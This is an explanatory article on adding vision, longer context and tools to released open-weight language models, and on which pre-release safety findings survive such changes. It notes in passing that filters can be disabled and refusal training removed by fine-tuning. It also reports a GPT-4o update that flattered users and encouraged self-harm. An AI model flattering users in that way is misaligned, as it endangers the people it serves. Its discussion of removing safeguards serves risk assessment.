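# Adding vision, long context and tool use to released language models

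## What a release fixes and what others can still change

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a developer adjusts during training, and together they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" to "open source", which people often use for such models, because most developers publish neither the training data nor the training pipeline. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the training, but they can continue it and attach parts and programs that the developer never supplied. An ability that someone adds after publication, such as image input or a longer memory for text, is a retrofit.

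A well-documented example is gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI published in August 2025 with the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. The trained model is a 60.8-gibibyte download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and can run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI also supplies the software that splits text into pieces, a format for conversations and sample programs for running tools.

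### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can replace or withdraw the model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI cannot withdraw those copies. Hugging Face could delete the model's page, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts such removals as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere.

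The provider of a closed model fixes a flaw for all its users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Safeguards outside the weights are even weaker because, as Casper and colleagues note, whoever runs the model can trivially disable a filter that screens its inputs or outputs. The remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights, which others can train further.

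### The machinery

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 of them. The model replaces each token with a vector, which in gpt-oss is a list of 2,880 numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (36 in gpt-oss-120b) that revise them. From the last vector it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because the layers work only on vectors, another network can also supply their input if it produces vectors of the right length and roughly the right kind.

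Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a shorter vector. It multiplies the token's query with its own key and the key of each earlier token, which gives one score per token, and converts the scores into proportions. The token then receives the values mixed in those proportions. Shuffling the earlier tokens would not change this mixture, so developers have to encode position separately. Many current models, including gpt-oss, use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that the score for a pair of tokens depends on the distance between them.

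A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. OpenAI lengthened the window of gpt-oss with YaRN, a method that rescales the rotation speeds in the model's position encoding by different amounts. According to SemiAnalysis' *gptoss 120b*, the configuration file sets the original number of positions to 4,096 and the scaling factor to 32, which gives a window of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 tokens. Only every other layer can attend to the full window, while the layers between attend to a band of 128 tokens.

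The second part of each layer processes each token separately and holds nearly all the weights. In gpt-oss it is a mixture of experts, in which a small router scores 128 sub-networks for each token and sends the token through the four with the highest scores. The model has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for any one token, so it runs much faster than its size suggests.

A chat template adds special tokens and fixed labels to raw text to mark who is speaking, and the developer trains the model on conversations in that format. OpenAI's template, called harmony, has five roles in a fixed order of authority (system, developer, user, assistant, tool) and separate channels for reasoning, calls to outside functions and the final answer. OpenAI says that using the format correctly is critical to getting the model's best capabilities. For example, software should delete the reasoning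 from the assistant's earlier turns before sending the conversation back to the model.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program around it, called a harness, to act. To search the web, for example, the model writes a structured request, and the harness carries out the search and adds the result to the context. An agent is a model that a harness keeps running in such a loop towards some goal. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, a Python environment and any function a developer describes in the prompt, and published a basic reference harness for each.

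Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It can change all the weights or keep some of them frozen. LoRA, a popular way to train fewer values, freezes an original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B. The software adds their product to W, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a square matrix 2,880 numbers on a side, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 8.3 million values, while LoRA with an inner dimension of 8 trains 46,080. The hobby project *gpt oss vl exp* used LoRA to help give gpt-oss-20b image input over one weekend for about $20.50. It distributes its 96 LoRA inserts and a 16.5-million-parameter adapter as a separate file beside OpenAI's unmodified weights.

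### The assessed configuration

An evaluator runs a model's weights with particular inputs, in particular software, for as long as the budget allows, so the result applies to that whole setup, not to the weights alone. The assessed configuration is the exact setup that someone tested before release, and it has six entries. The entries for gpt-oss-120b, taken from OpenAI's model card, are as follows.

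| Entry | gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI tested it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The published weights for most results; unpublished fine-tuned versions for the worst-case tests in biology and hacking |
| Input types | Text only |
| Context length | At most 131,072 tokens |
| Tools | Different for each test: none, a web browser, a terminal, functions described in the prompt, or a Linux machine with standard hacking tools |
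| Harness | OpenAI's own software for running tool calls, with some trials of a version that makes several attempts and selects among them |
| Computing budget | Mostly the highest of three reasoning levels; one attempt per task on standard benchmarks, up to twelve on hacking tasks |

The model card covers several configurations, so a reader has to check which one produced a given score. For instance, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b correctly answered only 16.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. It ran the test without a browser, and it notes that models that can look things up tend to make up less. The low score describes the weights without tools and is a poor guide to how the same weights would perform in a search product.

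Some of these entries can change results a great deal. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at the low reasoning level without tools and 97.9% at the high level with them, using the same weights. The choice of harness can matter less. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol on 274 general tasks in five harnesses. The model's mean score ranged only from 69.8 to 73.1, though it used about twice as many tokens per task in one harness as in another. However, the harness can still affect how models rank against each other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models, and found agreement of 0.85 on the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web. The second estimate is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.58), but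 even at the upper end, a different harness could change which model ranks first.

There is also no natural limit on the inference budget a model can be given. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests models with larger token allowances and repeated submissions in a single simple harness, and presents its results as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate search strategies might do better. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its hacking results. A score at release is therefore evidence that a model can do at least that well. Concluding that it can do no better requires some reason to think the evaluators tried about as hard as later users will.

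### Three kinds of change

Retrofits differ in how much of the released model they touch, and this affects how much of the original testing carries over.

The lightest leave every weight alone and change only settings, which here means everything around the weights: the configuration file, the chat template, the prompt, the tools and the harness. Someone who edits the scaling factor in gpt-oss-120b's configuration file from 32 to 64 doubles its nominal context window to 262,144 tokens. (Whether the model can make use of the extra room is a separate matter.)

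Other retrofits add newly trained parts and leave the original weights unchanged. The infrastructure company Baseten did this in *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, which connects an existing image-processing network to Z.AI's text model GLM-5.2 through a new network of 49.5 million parameters.

The remaining kind of change alters the weights. In one harmless example, mentioned in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into the gpt-oss-safeguard models, classifiers that check content against a written policy.

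LoRA leaves the original weights intact on disk, and a user can remove the addition by deleting a file. While it is loaded, though, the model computes with different matrices for every token, even in conversations unrelated to the new ability. By contrast, a frozen model with a separate image connector performs the same computation as before when given a prompt without images and the same settings. For judging whether old test results still apply, LoRA therefore counts as a change to the weights.

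### Which findings still hold

Whether a finding from before release still holds after any of these changes depends partly on whether it concerns capability or behaviour. Capability is what people can get a model to do, and behaviour is what it does when someone simply asks. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss-120b falls short of the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk is about capability. OpenAI's refusal tests are about behaviour. In a set of realistic, multi-turn conversations, the model avoided unsafe output in 69.2% of those about non-violent illicit acts and 81.7% of those about violent ones.

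Findings about a model's behaviour can easily stop holding once its weights change. Thinking Machines, which has released open-weight models of its own, holds that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard because users can train them away. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can erode safety training by accident. Findings are more reliable when the weights stay frozen, but they may not cover new kinds of input. If someone attached an image connector without changing the weights or settings, the refusal rates that OpenAI measured on text would still hold for text prompts, but they would not show how the model handles a harmful request that arrives as a picture.

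To keep refusals from hiding a capability, a developer can train them away before testing, as OpenAI did for biology and hacking and Thinking Machines did for its Inkling models. The results then don't depend on the model's willingness to answer, but they still depend on the other entries in the configuration. In the biology part of its card, OpenAI reasons that the text-only architecture inherently limits the model's use in laboratory work that depends on seeing things. That was a fair description of the model in August 2025, but the limit was specific to that configuration. Hugging Face now hosts autotrust's *vision-gpt-oss-120b*, a derivative that accepts an image together with a question. This doesn't show that the model is good at laboratory work, and someone would have to test it before drawing any conclusion about OpenAI's threshold.

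Changing only a model's settings can also undercut a capability finding. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data, and filtering is among the safeguards for open-weight models that are hardest to reverse by fine-tuning. Filtering controls what the model has learned, but as Tse and colleagues point out, it does not stop the model from using dangerous information that a search tool or a document collection places in its context. OpenAI ran several of its biology tests with a browser that blocked certain sites, so its results cover part of this route, but not a private library that a user assembles to supply such information.

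Under the same framework, developers should consider a range of possible modified versions before release, and re-test the affected parts after any material change in training data, post-training, architecture, tool use and agent capabilities, or mode of release. The list does not name input types or context length, though both could count as architecture. A larger gap is that the rule is addressed to developers, who can follow it for their own changes, but others can also modify a released model. Baseten states that neither Z.AI nor Moonshot AI, whose image network it used, had any part in its work.

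## Adding image input to a text model

Giving a text model image input means supplying its layers with vectors made from pictures. Builders usually choose a network that already turns images into features, connect it to the language model, train the connection on images with captions, and then train on questions about images. They still disagree about whether the language model itself has to change.

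### Encoders and connectors

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of feature vectors. It cuts the image into small square patches, gives each patch a vector, and passes the vectors through attention layers, which can update each vector with information from all the others. Google's SigLIP-SO400M, a common choice, divides a 384 × 384 pixel image into a grid of 27 × 27 patches and produces 729 vectors of 1,152 numbers each. Google trained it to match images with their captions, so the features already reflect what captions tend to mention.

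Builders rarely train an image encoder from scratch. According to Baseten's *GLM 5.2 With Vision*, Moonshot AI made the encoder for its Kimi K2.6 model by training SigLIP-SO400M further, and it makes up only about 0.04% of Kimi's parameters. Because Moonshot published the weights, others can detach the encoder and use it in other models.

The encoder's vectors are the wrong length for the language model, whose layers have never processed similar vectors. The simplest solution is a projector, a small network that maps image features into the vector space of the language model's tokens. The software places the projected vectors among the text vectors in the prompt, and the model processes them like text tokens. Images therefore take up part of the context window. To save space, many projectors first merge each 2 × 2 block of patches, joining four vectors of 1,152 numbers into one of 4,608.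 In Baseten's retrofit of GLM-5.2, this reduces an image of 16,384 patches to 4,096 tokens.

Cross-attention keeps the image out of the prompt. The builder adds attention layers that compute queries from the text tokens and keys and values from the image features, so each text token can draw information from the image. DeepMind's Flamingo used this design in 2022, and umans-ai's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-Vision* uses it to connect Kimi K3's encoder to a DeepSeek text model. Requests without an image bypass the added parts, as they do with a projector. The combined model scored 54.56% on the validation questions of MMMU, a test of college-level problems with images. umans-ai lists a score of 58.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a far smaller model built for images.

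### The LLaVA recipe

Most projector retrofits descend from LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced. LLaVA connected OpenAI's image encoder CLIP to the open language model Vicuna through a projector, which was a single matrix W. The projector turned the image features Z into the vectors H = WZ, which entered the language model.

The first training stage aligned the two networks. Liu and colleagues paired each of 595,000 captioned images with a request to describe it briefly, and trained W to make the original caption more probable as the answer. They froze both the encoder and the language model, but the error signal still passed back through the language model's layers to reach W. W therefore adapted to that particular language model, and a projector trained for one language model is generally useless with another.

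In the second stage, Liu and colleagues updated the language model along with W and kept only the encoder frozen. They trained on 158,000 examples of conversation, detailed description and reasoning about images. GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images.

Both stages improved LLaVA's results. On 90 questions about 30 images, graded by GPT-4, LLaVA scored 85.1% as high as a text-only GPT-4 that was given correct descriptions of the images. Without the second stage, it scored only 21.5% as high. Skipping the first stage lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 90.92% to 85.81%.

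LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, has a two-layer projector and takes larger images. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes how Liu, Li and colleagues trained it on 558,000 caption pairs and then 665,000 instruction examples, many of them from academic question sets. In late 2023, adding image input to a 13-billion-parameter model this way took about 6 hours for the first stage and 20 for the second on one machine with eight Nvidia A100 processors, roughly twice as long as for the original LLaVA. Randomly dropping up to 75% of the training data did not significantly reduce performance.

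### Baseten's GLM-5.2 retrofit

In July 2026, Baseten published a retrofit that applies the recipe to a much larger backbone (the released model on which a retrofit is built). The backbone, GLM-5.2, is a mixture of experts with 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion of them for each token. Baseten took the encoder from Kimi K2.6, froze both it and the backbone, and trained only a randomly initialized projector.

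The first phase used 66,000 public images with questions and answers. Baseten made two passes through the data in batches of 64, and each pass took 1,035 steps. Around step 900, the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the training answers) dropped sharply. Someone who judged the run at step 800 could easily have concluded that the method didn't work. Baseten calls the drop grokking, but researchers normally use that word for a model that starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, and here the training loss itself fell during the first pass.

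Baseten got the drop only with short answers. It hypothesizes that long descriptions contain a lot of wording that GLM-5.2 would not have chosen, so the loss stays high however well the projector conveys the image. But after this phase of training on short answers, the model almost never reasoned before answering a question about an image, although its weights were those of a reasoning model.

Baseten restored the reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favours those that earn a reward. The first four batches of 512 examples contained no reasoning. The fifth contained one instance, and the update from that batch made reasoning more frequent. The reward then climbed towards 0.8. Baseten changed only the projector throughout, so changes to the image vectors alone switched the frozen model between answering at once and reasoning first.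 The vectors must therefore have carried more than a description of the picture, which text-only tests of GLM-5.2 would not have shown.

The finished model scored 55% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Baseten equates this score with that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It is hard to tell how much of the score depends on the images, because strong language models can answer many questions about pictures from the wording alone. In the LLaVA experiments, text-only GPT-4 answered 70.75% of the ScienceQA questions that came with an image. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that the text-only models of 2024 could answer, but GLM-5.2 is much stronger than those models. Baseten doesn't report a run with the images withheld, which would show how much they contribute to the score.

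### The DeepSeek V4 Flash connector

*DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-NVFP4*, by a480, credits Baseten for the approach and applies it to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a mixture of experts with 284 billion parameters. The work is for WebBrain, a project to build browser agents that can work from screenshots. It again uses the Kimi K2.6 encoder, and both the encoder and the language model stay frozen. The projector normalises each patch vector, merges 2 × 2 blocks, and applies two linear layers with a fixed nonlinear function between them.

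| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation over 1,152 features | 1,152 scales + 1,152 shifts | 2,304 |
| First linear layer, 4,608 to 4,608 | 4,608 × 4,608 + 4,608 biases | 21,238,272 |
| Second linear layer, 4,608 to 4,096 | 4,608 × 4,096 + 4,096 biases | 18,878,464 |
| Total | | 40,119,040 |

The merging step and the nonlinear function have no trainable parameters. GLM-5.2 represents each token with 6,144 numbers, compared with 4,096 in DeepSeek V4 Flash. Using 6,144 in the last layer gives a total of 49,558,272 parameters, in line with the 49.5 million that Baseten reports. The size of such a projector therefore depends on the lengths of its input and output vectors and hardly at all on the language model's size. This projector has about 0.014% as many parameters as its backbone.

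DeepSeek V4 Flash's architecture posed a problem that GLM-5.2's did not. In most mixture-of-experts models, the router scores the experts from the token's current vector, so it can process an image vector like any other. DeepSeek V4 Flash also uses hash routing, which picks experts by a fixed rule from the token's vocabulary ID, and a projected image vector has no such ID. a480 keeps the real IDs for text and assigns image positions IDs from a fixed list of 64. It repeats the list as needed, up to eight times for an image with the maximum of 512 merged tokens. Where hash routing applies, the choice of experts therefore depends on a patch's place in the sequence, not on what the patch shows.

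Training used 100,000 examples. It also required an uncompressed 16-bit copy of the backbone, because the software for DeepSeek's compressed weights cannot pass the error signal back to the projector. At two bytes per parameter, the copy takes up about 568 gigabytes, so training needed several data-centre processors even though it updated few parameters.

Daily News' *Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision via a 40M-Parameter Connector* reports a cost of about $2,000. It is an unsigned summary that gives no source for the figure, and a480 gives no cost. The figure may well be right, but it has not been confirmed. The quality of the result is nearly as uncertain. The connector passed two brief trials with live images, but a480 has published no benchmark scores and does not regard the model as ready for production.

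### Do mixtures of experts need more than a projector?

Kaufmann's *GPT-OSS-20B-Vision* states that training only the projector "completely fails" on mixtures of experts. Kaufmann had followed the LLaVA route with gpt-oss-20b, training a projector on captions and then on instructions while the language model stayed frozen, and got incoherent text. Kaufmann's explanation is that the router had never processed image vectors and sent them to the wrong experts. Adding LoRA to the language model produced something usable. *GPT-OSS-20B-Vision Preview (Proof of Concept)* (Kaufmann, 2026) reports that the model could identify objects and describe scenes after 22% of the planned training.

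Four other projects have trained only a connector on a frozen mixture-of-experts model, at least in their first stage, and in all four this training produced some image understanding.

| Project | Backbone | Trained parameters | Data and training length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann, failed run | gpt-oss-20b | Projector; size unpublished | 558,000 caption pairs, then instructions; steps unpublished | Incoherent text |
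| *gpt oss vl exp*, first stage | gpt-oss-20b | 16.5 million | Mostly diagrams; 1,250 steps | Reads labels in a diagram |
| autotrust | gpt-oss-120b | About 68 million, from the layer sizes | Documents, charts, diagrams and photographs; steps unpublished | 43.7% on MMMU |
| a480 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.1 million | 100,000 examples; steps unpublished | Passes two brief image trials |
| Baseten | GLM-5.2 | 49.5 million | 66,000 images, about 2,070 steps, then reinforcement learning | 55% on MMMU-Pro |

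Baseten's result is the strongest of these, but it differs from Kaufmann's run in almost every respect. GLM-5.2 has about 36 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b, and Moonshot had already trained the encoder further for use with a language model. One could defend Kaufmann's claim by arguing that a small mixture-of-experts model is harder to adapt.

The hobby project *gpt oss vl exp* makes that defence difficult. It uses the same backbone as Kaufmann and a newer version of the same encoder. When only the adapter was trained, the loss fell from 7.52 to 1.13, and the frozen model then reasoned about a parallelogram using point labels that appeared only in the image. The general claim is therefore false, even for the model on which Kaufmann based it.

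A weaker claim may still be true, namely that gpt-oss works better with images if the backbone adapts a little. The maker of *gpt oss vl exp* added LoRA in a second stage and later compared the finished model with and without it on one question about a map. With LoRA, the model correctly named the United States. Without it, the model invented geography and fell into a loop of repeated text. This is a single question, though, and if the adapter went on training alongside LoRA, then removing LoRA separates two parts that had adjusted to each other. On a 24-question test the project got about 40% right across both stages, which suggests that LoRA made the output more stable without making the model much better at seeing. (With so few questions, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.)

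It is unclear why Kaufmann's first run failed. Lack of data is an unlikely cause, since Kaufmann's caption pairs outnumber Baseten's images by more than eight to one. Training length is harder to judge because Kaufmann has not published the failed run's number of steps, batch size or learning rate. Long answers, which are common in LLaVA's instruction data, could have hidden the projector's progress, as Baseten found.

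The prompt format may also have caused the failure. Kaufmann's sample code puts the image vectors before a plain sentence, without the role markers OpenAI used in training gpt-oss, whereas *gpt oss vl exp* puts them inside a properly formatted conversation. If the failed run also left out the markers, gpt-oss-20b might have produced poor text with or without an image. LoRA could have fixed either problem by training the backbone on the answers and format in use, so its success is weak evidence that the router caused the failure.

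There are also reasons to doubt the routing explanation. The names of the matrices Kaufmann lists for LoRA normally refer to parts of the attention layers and the experts, not the router, so the router's weights stayed the same and only the vectors reaching it changed. Training a projector also changes those vectors. And if bad routing were enough to ruin the output, a480's connector should have done badly, because some of its routing doesn't depend on the image at all. Both trials were brief, so they are only weak evidence against the routing explanation.

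None of the five projects reports which experts process the image vectors. A direct test would be to train a projector alone and a projector with LoRA on the same backbone and data, and record the router's choices in both runs. Without this test, the results show only that projector-only training can succeed on a mixture of experts, and Kaufmann's failure still has several possible causes.

### Freezing or tuning the backbone

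The best argument for freezing is that earlier test results on text carry over, as long as the settings and software also stay the same. The software condition matters because a retrofit often needs custom code to run. a480 still lists a check that text-only output matches the original as unfinished, even though the weights are an exact copy. autotrust cites a score of 97.5% on part of HumanEval, a programming test, as a sign that text ability survived, but gives no score from before the change for comparison.

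Freezing also reduces the computing resources needed for training, because the processors don't have to store updates for billions of weights. For *gpt oss vl exp*, training 24.5 million parameters in all took about seven hours on one A100, including the failed launches.

The argument for tuning the language model is that a small connector may be unable to control a large model's output. Liu and colleagues cite InstructBLIP, an earlier system whose builders trained only the connector on visual instructions. When asked to explain in detail whether a picture was unusual, InstructBLIP answered "yes". Many of its training questions had one-word answers, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the connector had too little capacity to indicate when a longer answer was needed. They tuned the language model instead, and explicitly asked for a short answer when a question called for one.

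Baseten solved a similar problem without changing the backbone, so the argument is weaker than it looked in 2023. It still has some force, since Baseten was restoring a behavior that GLM-5.2 already had. A projector can only use what is already in the frozen weights, so a task that requires new knowledge or an unfamiliar kind of output may need more than a projector.

The LLaVA experiments do not settle the question either. Leaving out LLaVA's second stage removed both the instruction data and the tuning, so the fall from 85.1% to 21.5% could be due to either or both. Comparing LLaVA with InstructBLIP does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the two models also differed in their connectors and data.

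A possible compromise is to tune with LoRA and load the adapter only for requests that contain an image, so that text conversations keep the original weights. *gpt oss vl exp* allows this because its LoRA is a separate file. Kaufmann instead merged the LoRA matrices into the published weights, so anyone who runs that download gets a modified model for text too. Whether old test results still apply therefore depends as much on how the builder packaged the LoRA as on the decision to use it.

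### Small text, wrong places and invented details

Models with added vision tend to fail most predictably on small text, because detail that the encoder loses cannot reach the language model. Kaufmann's version shrinks every picture to 384 pixels square, and a480 trained with at most 512 tokens per image, an eighth of the maximum in Baseten's retrofit. On a screenshot or a scanned page, such a model may describe the layout correctly but misread or skip the words. LLaVA-1.5 partly remedies this by dividing a large image into tiles, encoding each one separately and adding a reduced copy of the whole. This raised the 13-billion-parameter version's score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, from 61.3% to only 62.5%, so resolution was evidently not the only limit.

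Location errors occur when a question depends on where things are or which properties belong together. Liu and colleagues showed LLaVA a picture of a fridge that contained strawberries and yogurt, and asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt in it. LLaVA wrongly answered yes. It had the features for both items but failed to keep them apart. Miscounting and confusing left with right are related errors. Both a480 and umans-ai warn that their models are unreliable at locating small things, which matters most for an agent that has to click on them.

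Invented details are harder to notice because the answer reads as fluently as a correct one. Depending on the settings, *gpt oss vl exp* identified an orange cat as a pig or a rabbit, and it described an orange sunset sky as blue. Its maker attributes the errors to a training set of mostly diagrams, from which the adapter never learned the colours of objects.

Better data can reduce such errors considerably. The original LLaVA tended to answer yes to any yes-or-no question because its training data had few examples where the answer was no. On the hardest part of POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 70.1 out of 100 and LLaVA-1.5 scored 84.2. Dividing the image into tiles added only half a point for the 13-billion-parameter version. Liu and colleagues also warn that more detailed training answers help only if the model can detect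 the details, because otherwise it learns to describe things that it cannot.

The language model's own knowledge can make a wrong answer more convincing. Baseten showed its retrofit of GLM-5.2 a photograph of Stephen Hawking, whose name appears nowhere in the training data. The model identified him 26% of the time, and its most common other answers were Albert Einstein, Richard Feynman and Oppenheimer. The projector had apparently conveyed something close to "famous physicist", and GLM-5.2 filled in a name. Users would see an unreliable answer delivered with confidence. The retrofit also gave the model a new ability to identify people from photographs, which Baseten had not trained for and which evaluators would miss if they tested only the subjects in the training data.

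## How added vision compares with vision trained in from the start

Adding images to a model first trained on text alone is called late fusion. In early fusion, or native multimodal training, a developer mixes images and text from the start of pretraining. Retrofits that keep the language model's weights frozen score roughly 25 to 40 percentage points below the best open models whose own developers trained them on images. When Moonshot varied only the timing of visual training, scores moved by less than five points, so most of the gap probably comes from how much visual training a model gets and whether that training can change the language model's weights.

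### What a fair comparison needs

To measure the effect of adding vision later, an experimenter would train two models of the same size on the same data with the same computing budget, changing only when images enter training. The experimenter would then test both on the same version of the same benchmark, using the same evaluation software. Outside groups that add vision to a released model can rarely make this comparison, because there is usually no matching model trained with images from the start.

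A comparison also needs a text-only control, in which the model answers the same questions without the images. *Training a Qwen 3-8B Vision Bridge*, by ryan-goodfire, is a good example. The project gave the text model Qwen3-8B image input and compared the result with LLaVA-1.5-7B and with Qwen3-VL-8B, a professionally trained vision model on the same backbone. All the scores come from one evaluation harness, which reproduced LLaVA's published results to within 1.6 points.

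| Benchmark | Gain from seeing the image | Lead over LLaVA-1.5-7B | Lead over Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | +54.5 | +15.4 | −20.0 |
| GQA (objects and their relations) | +26.9 | +4.3 | +3.3 |
| POPE (is this object present?) | +41.8 | +2.2 | −0.8 |
| MMMU (college-level problems) | +1.6 | +9.9 | −4.1 |

The retrofit roughly matches the professional model at recognising objects and relations but falls far behind at reading text in images. MMMU hardly measures its vision, because the model scored 43.0% without the images and 44.6% with them, a difference of 14 questions out of 900. Its lead of almost ten points over LLaVA therefore comes from Qwen3-8B being a better language model than the one LLaVA uses.

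The control also catches setup mistakes. According to *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, the documentation of another GLM-5.2 retrofit, GLM's chat template replaces images with a notice that the model can't see them. The operator has to set a particular server option to prevent this. An evaluator who forgot the option would be testing the model without images, and could still get a respectable score on MMMU.

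### MMMU and MMMU-Pro

MMMU consists of questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, each with at least one image, such as a chart, a diagram or a painting. Most published scores are for its 900 validation questions, most of which are multiple choice, usually with four options.

MMMU-Pro, from 2024, leaves out questions that text-only models could answer and raises the number of options to as many as ten, which cuts the score from guessing from about 25% to about 10%. It also adds a version in which the model has to read the whole question from a picture. The usual headline score averages the ten-option version and the picture version. When the benchmark came out, models scored 16.8 to 26.9 points lower on it than on MMMU.

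That drop has since shrunk, and it differs between models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives both scores for several models. The Kimi K2.5 model falls from 84.3% on MMMU to 78.5% on MMMU-Pro, a drop of 5.8 points, while Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B falls by 11.3 points. Baseten's 55% on MMMU-Pro could therefore correspond to anything from about 61% to 82% on MMMU, depending on which of these drops is applied. Comparing it directly with GLM-5.2-VL's 52.0% on MMMU gives a lead of three points, but the real lead is probably larger.

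### The published scores

Three retrofits with frozen backbones have MMMU scores, and Baseten's has an MMMU-Pro score. For comparison, *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes vision models that a Shanghai laboratory built from other developers' text models by training all the weights. NVIDIA lists an MMMU-Pro score for Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model.

| Model | Visual training | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | Source |
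|---|---|---|---|---|
| vision-gpt-oss-120b | Outsiders, frozen backbone | 43.7 | | autotrust |
| GLM-5.2-VL | Outsiders, frozen backbone | 52.0 | | *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-Vision | Outsiders, frozen backbone | 54.6 | | umans-ai |
| GLM-5.2-Vision | Outsiders, frozen backbone | | 55 | Baseten |
| InternVL3.5 on gpt-oss-20b | Outsiders, all weights | 72.6 | | Wang and colleagues |
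| InternVL3.5 on Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outsiders, all weights | 75.6 | | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | Own developer | 80.6 | 69.3 | *Kimi K2.5* |
| Kimi K2.5 | Own developer | 84.3 | 78.5 | *Kimi K2.5* |
| Kimi K3 | Own developer | | 81.6 | NVIDIA |

The MMMU scores of the frozen retrofits are weak evidence that these models can interpret images. Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than any of their backbones, scored 43.0% without the images, while vision-gpt-oss-120b scored 43.7% with them. The harnesses differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a model can score this high without images. GLM-5.2-VL did best in the humanities and social sciences (70.8%) and worst in business (43.3%). That might show where the backbone's general knowledge helps most, but checking this would require a run without images.

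The two gpt-oss models are the most informative pair in the table. With all its weights trained, gpt-oss-20b scored 29 points higher than gpt-oss-120b did with a frozen backbone, although it has less than a fifth of the parameters. Outside developers added vision to both, starting from a finished text model, so neither of those circumstances can explain the gap between the leading models and the models given vision with a frozen backbone.

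The training differed. Wang and colleagues first trained on about 250 billion tokens of mixed text and image data, then on another 130 billion tokens of higher-quality conversations and reasoning, and finished with reinforcement learning. Some of the 29 points may come from test settings, since autotrust gives no reasoning level for its MMMU score and gpt-oss is sensitive to that setting.

This matters for judging a release, because many organisations can afford training on that scale. A rough calculation gives about 10,000 H100-hours before reinforcement learning, assuming six operations per active parameter per token and processors running at 30% of peak speed. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b. For evaluators estimating how well a text model could handle images after release, InternVL3.5 is a better guide than the hobby projects, which greatly understate that ability.

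The top scores also come from generous test settings. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, specifies maximum reasoning effort, and the score rises from 81.6% to 83.4% when the model can run Python on the image.

Labels such as "native" are a poor guide to what a developer did. Wang and colleagues call their first stage native pre-training, though it begins with finished language models. Moonshot also calls Kimi K2.5 native, but it started from a nearly final version of Kimi K2, already trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, and then trained it on another 15 trillion of text and images, so images were introduced about halfway through. *Kimi K2.5* cites Qwen3-VL, which still scores 80.6% on MMMU, as an example of adding visual data late. It's more useful to ask when images were added, how many there were and which weights the training could change.

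### The same visual training on gpt-oss and Qwen3

Wang and colleagues applied the same recipe and type of vision encoder to gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so their results show how much the choice of backbone matters. The Qwen3 version leads by 3.0 points on both MMMU and the average of seven visual reasoning tests. Its largest lead is 7.0 points, on the mathematics test WeMath, and it trails slightly on the logic test LogicVista. When a second model chose the best of several attempts, the MMMU gap narrowed to one point. Qwen3-30B-A3B also has about 50% more parameters, so a small lead is unsurprising.

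Chou, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how the two finished models reason. They ran both on the MMMU validation questions with identical settings, measured accuracy and reasoning length, and then had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 classify the errors and the style of the answers. They also published a visual reasoning dataset for training gpt-oss to reason at length about images, which suggests that they considered the standard recipe inadequate for teaching this.

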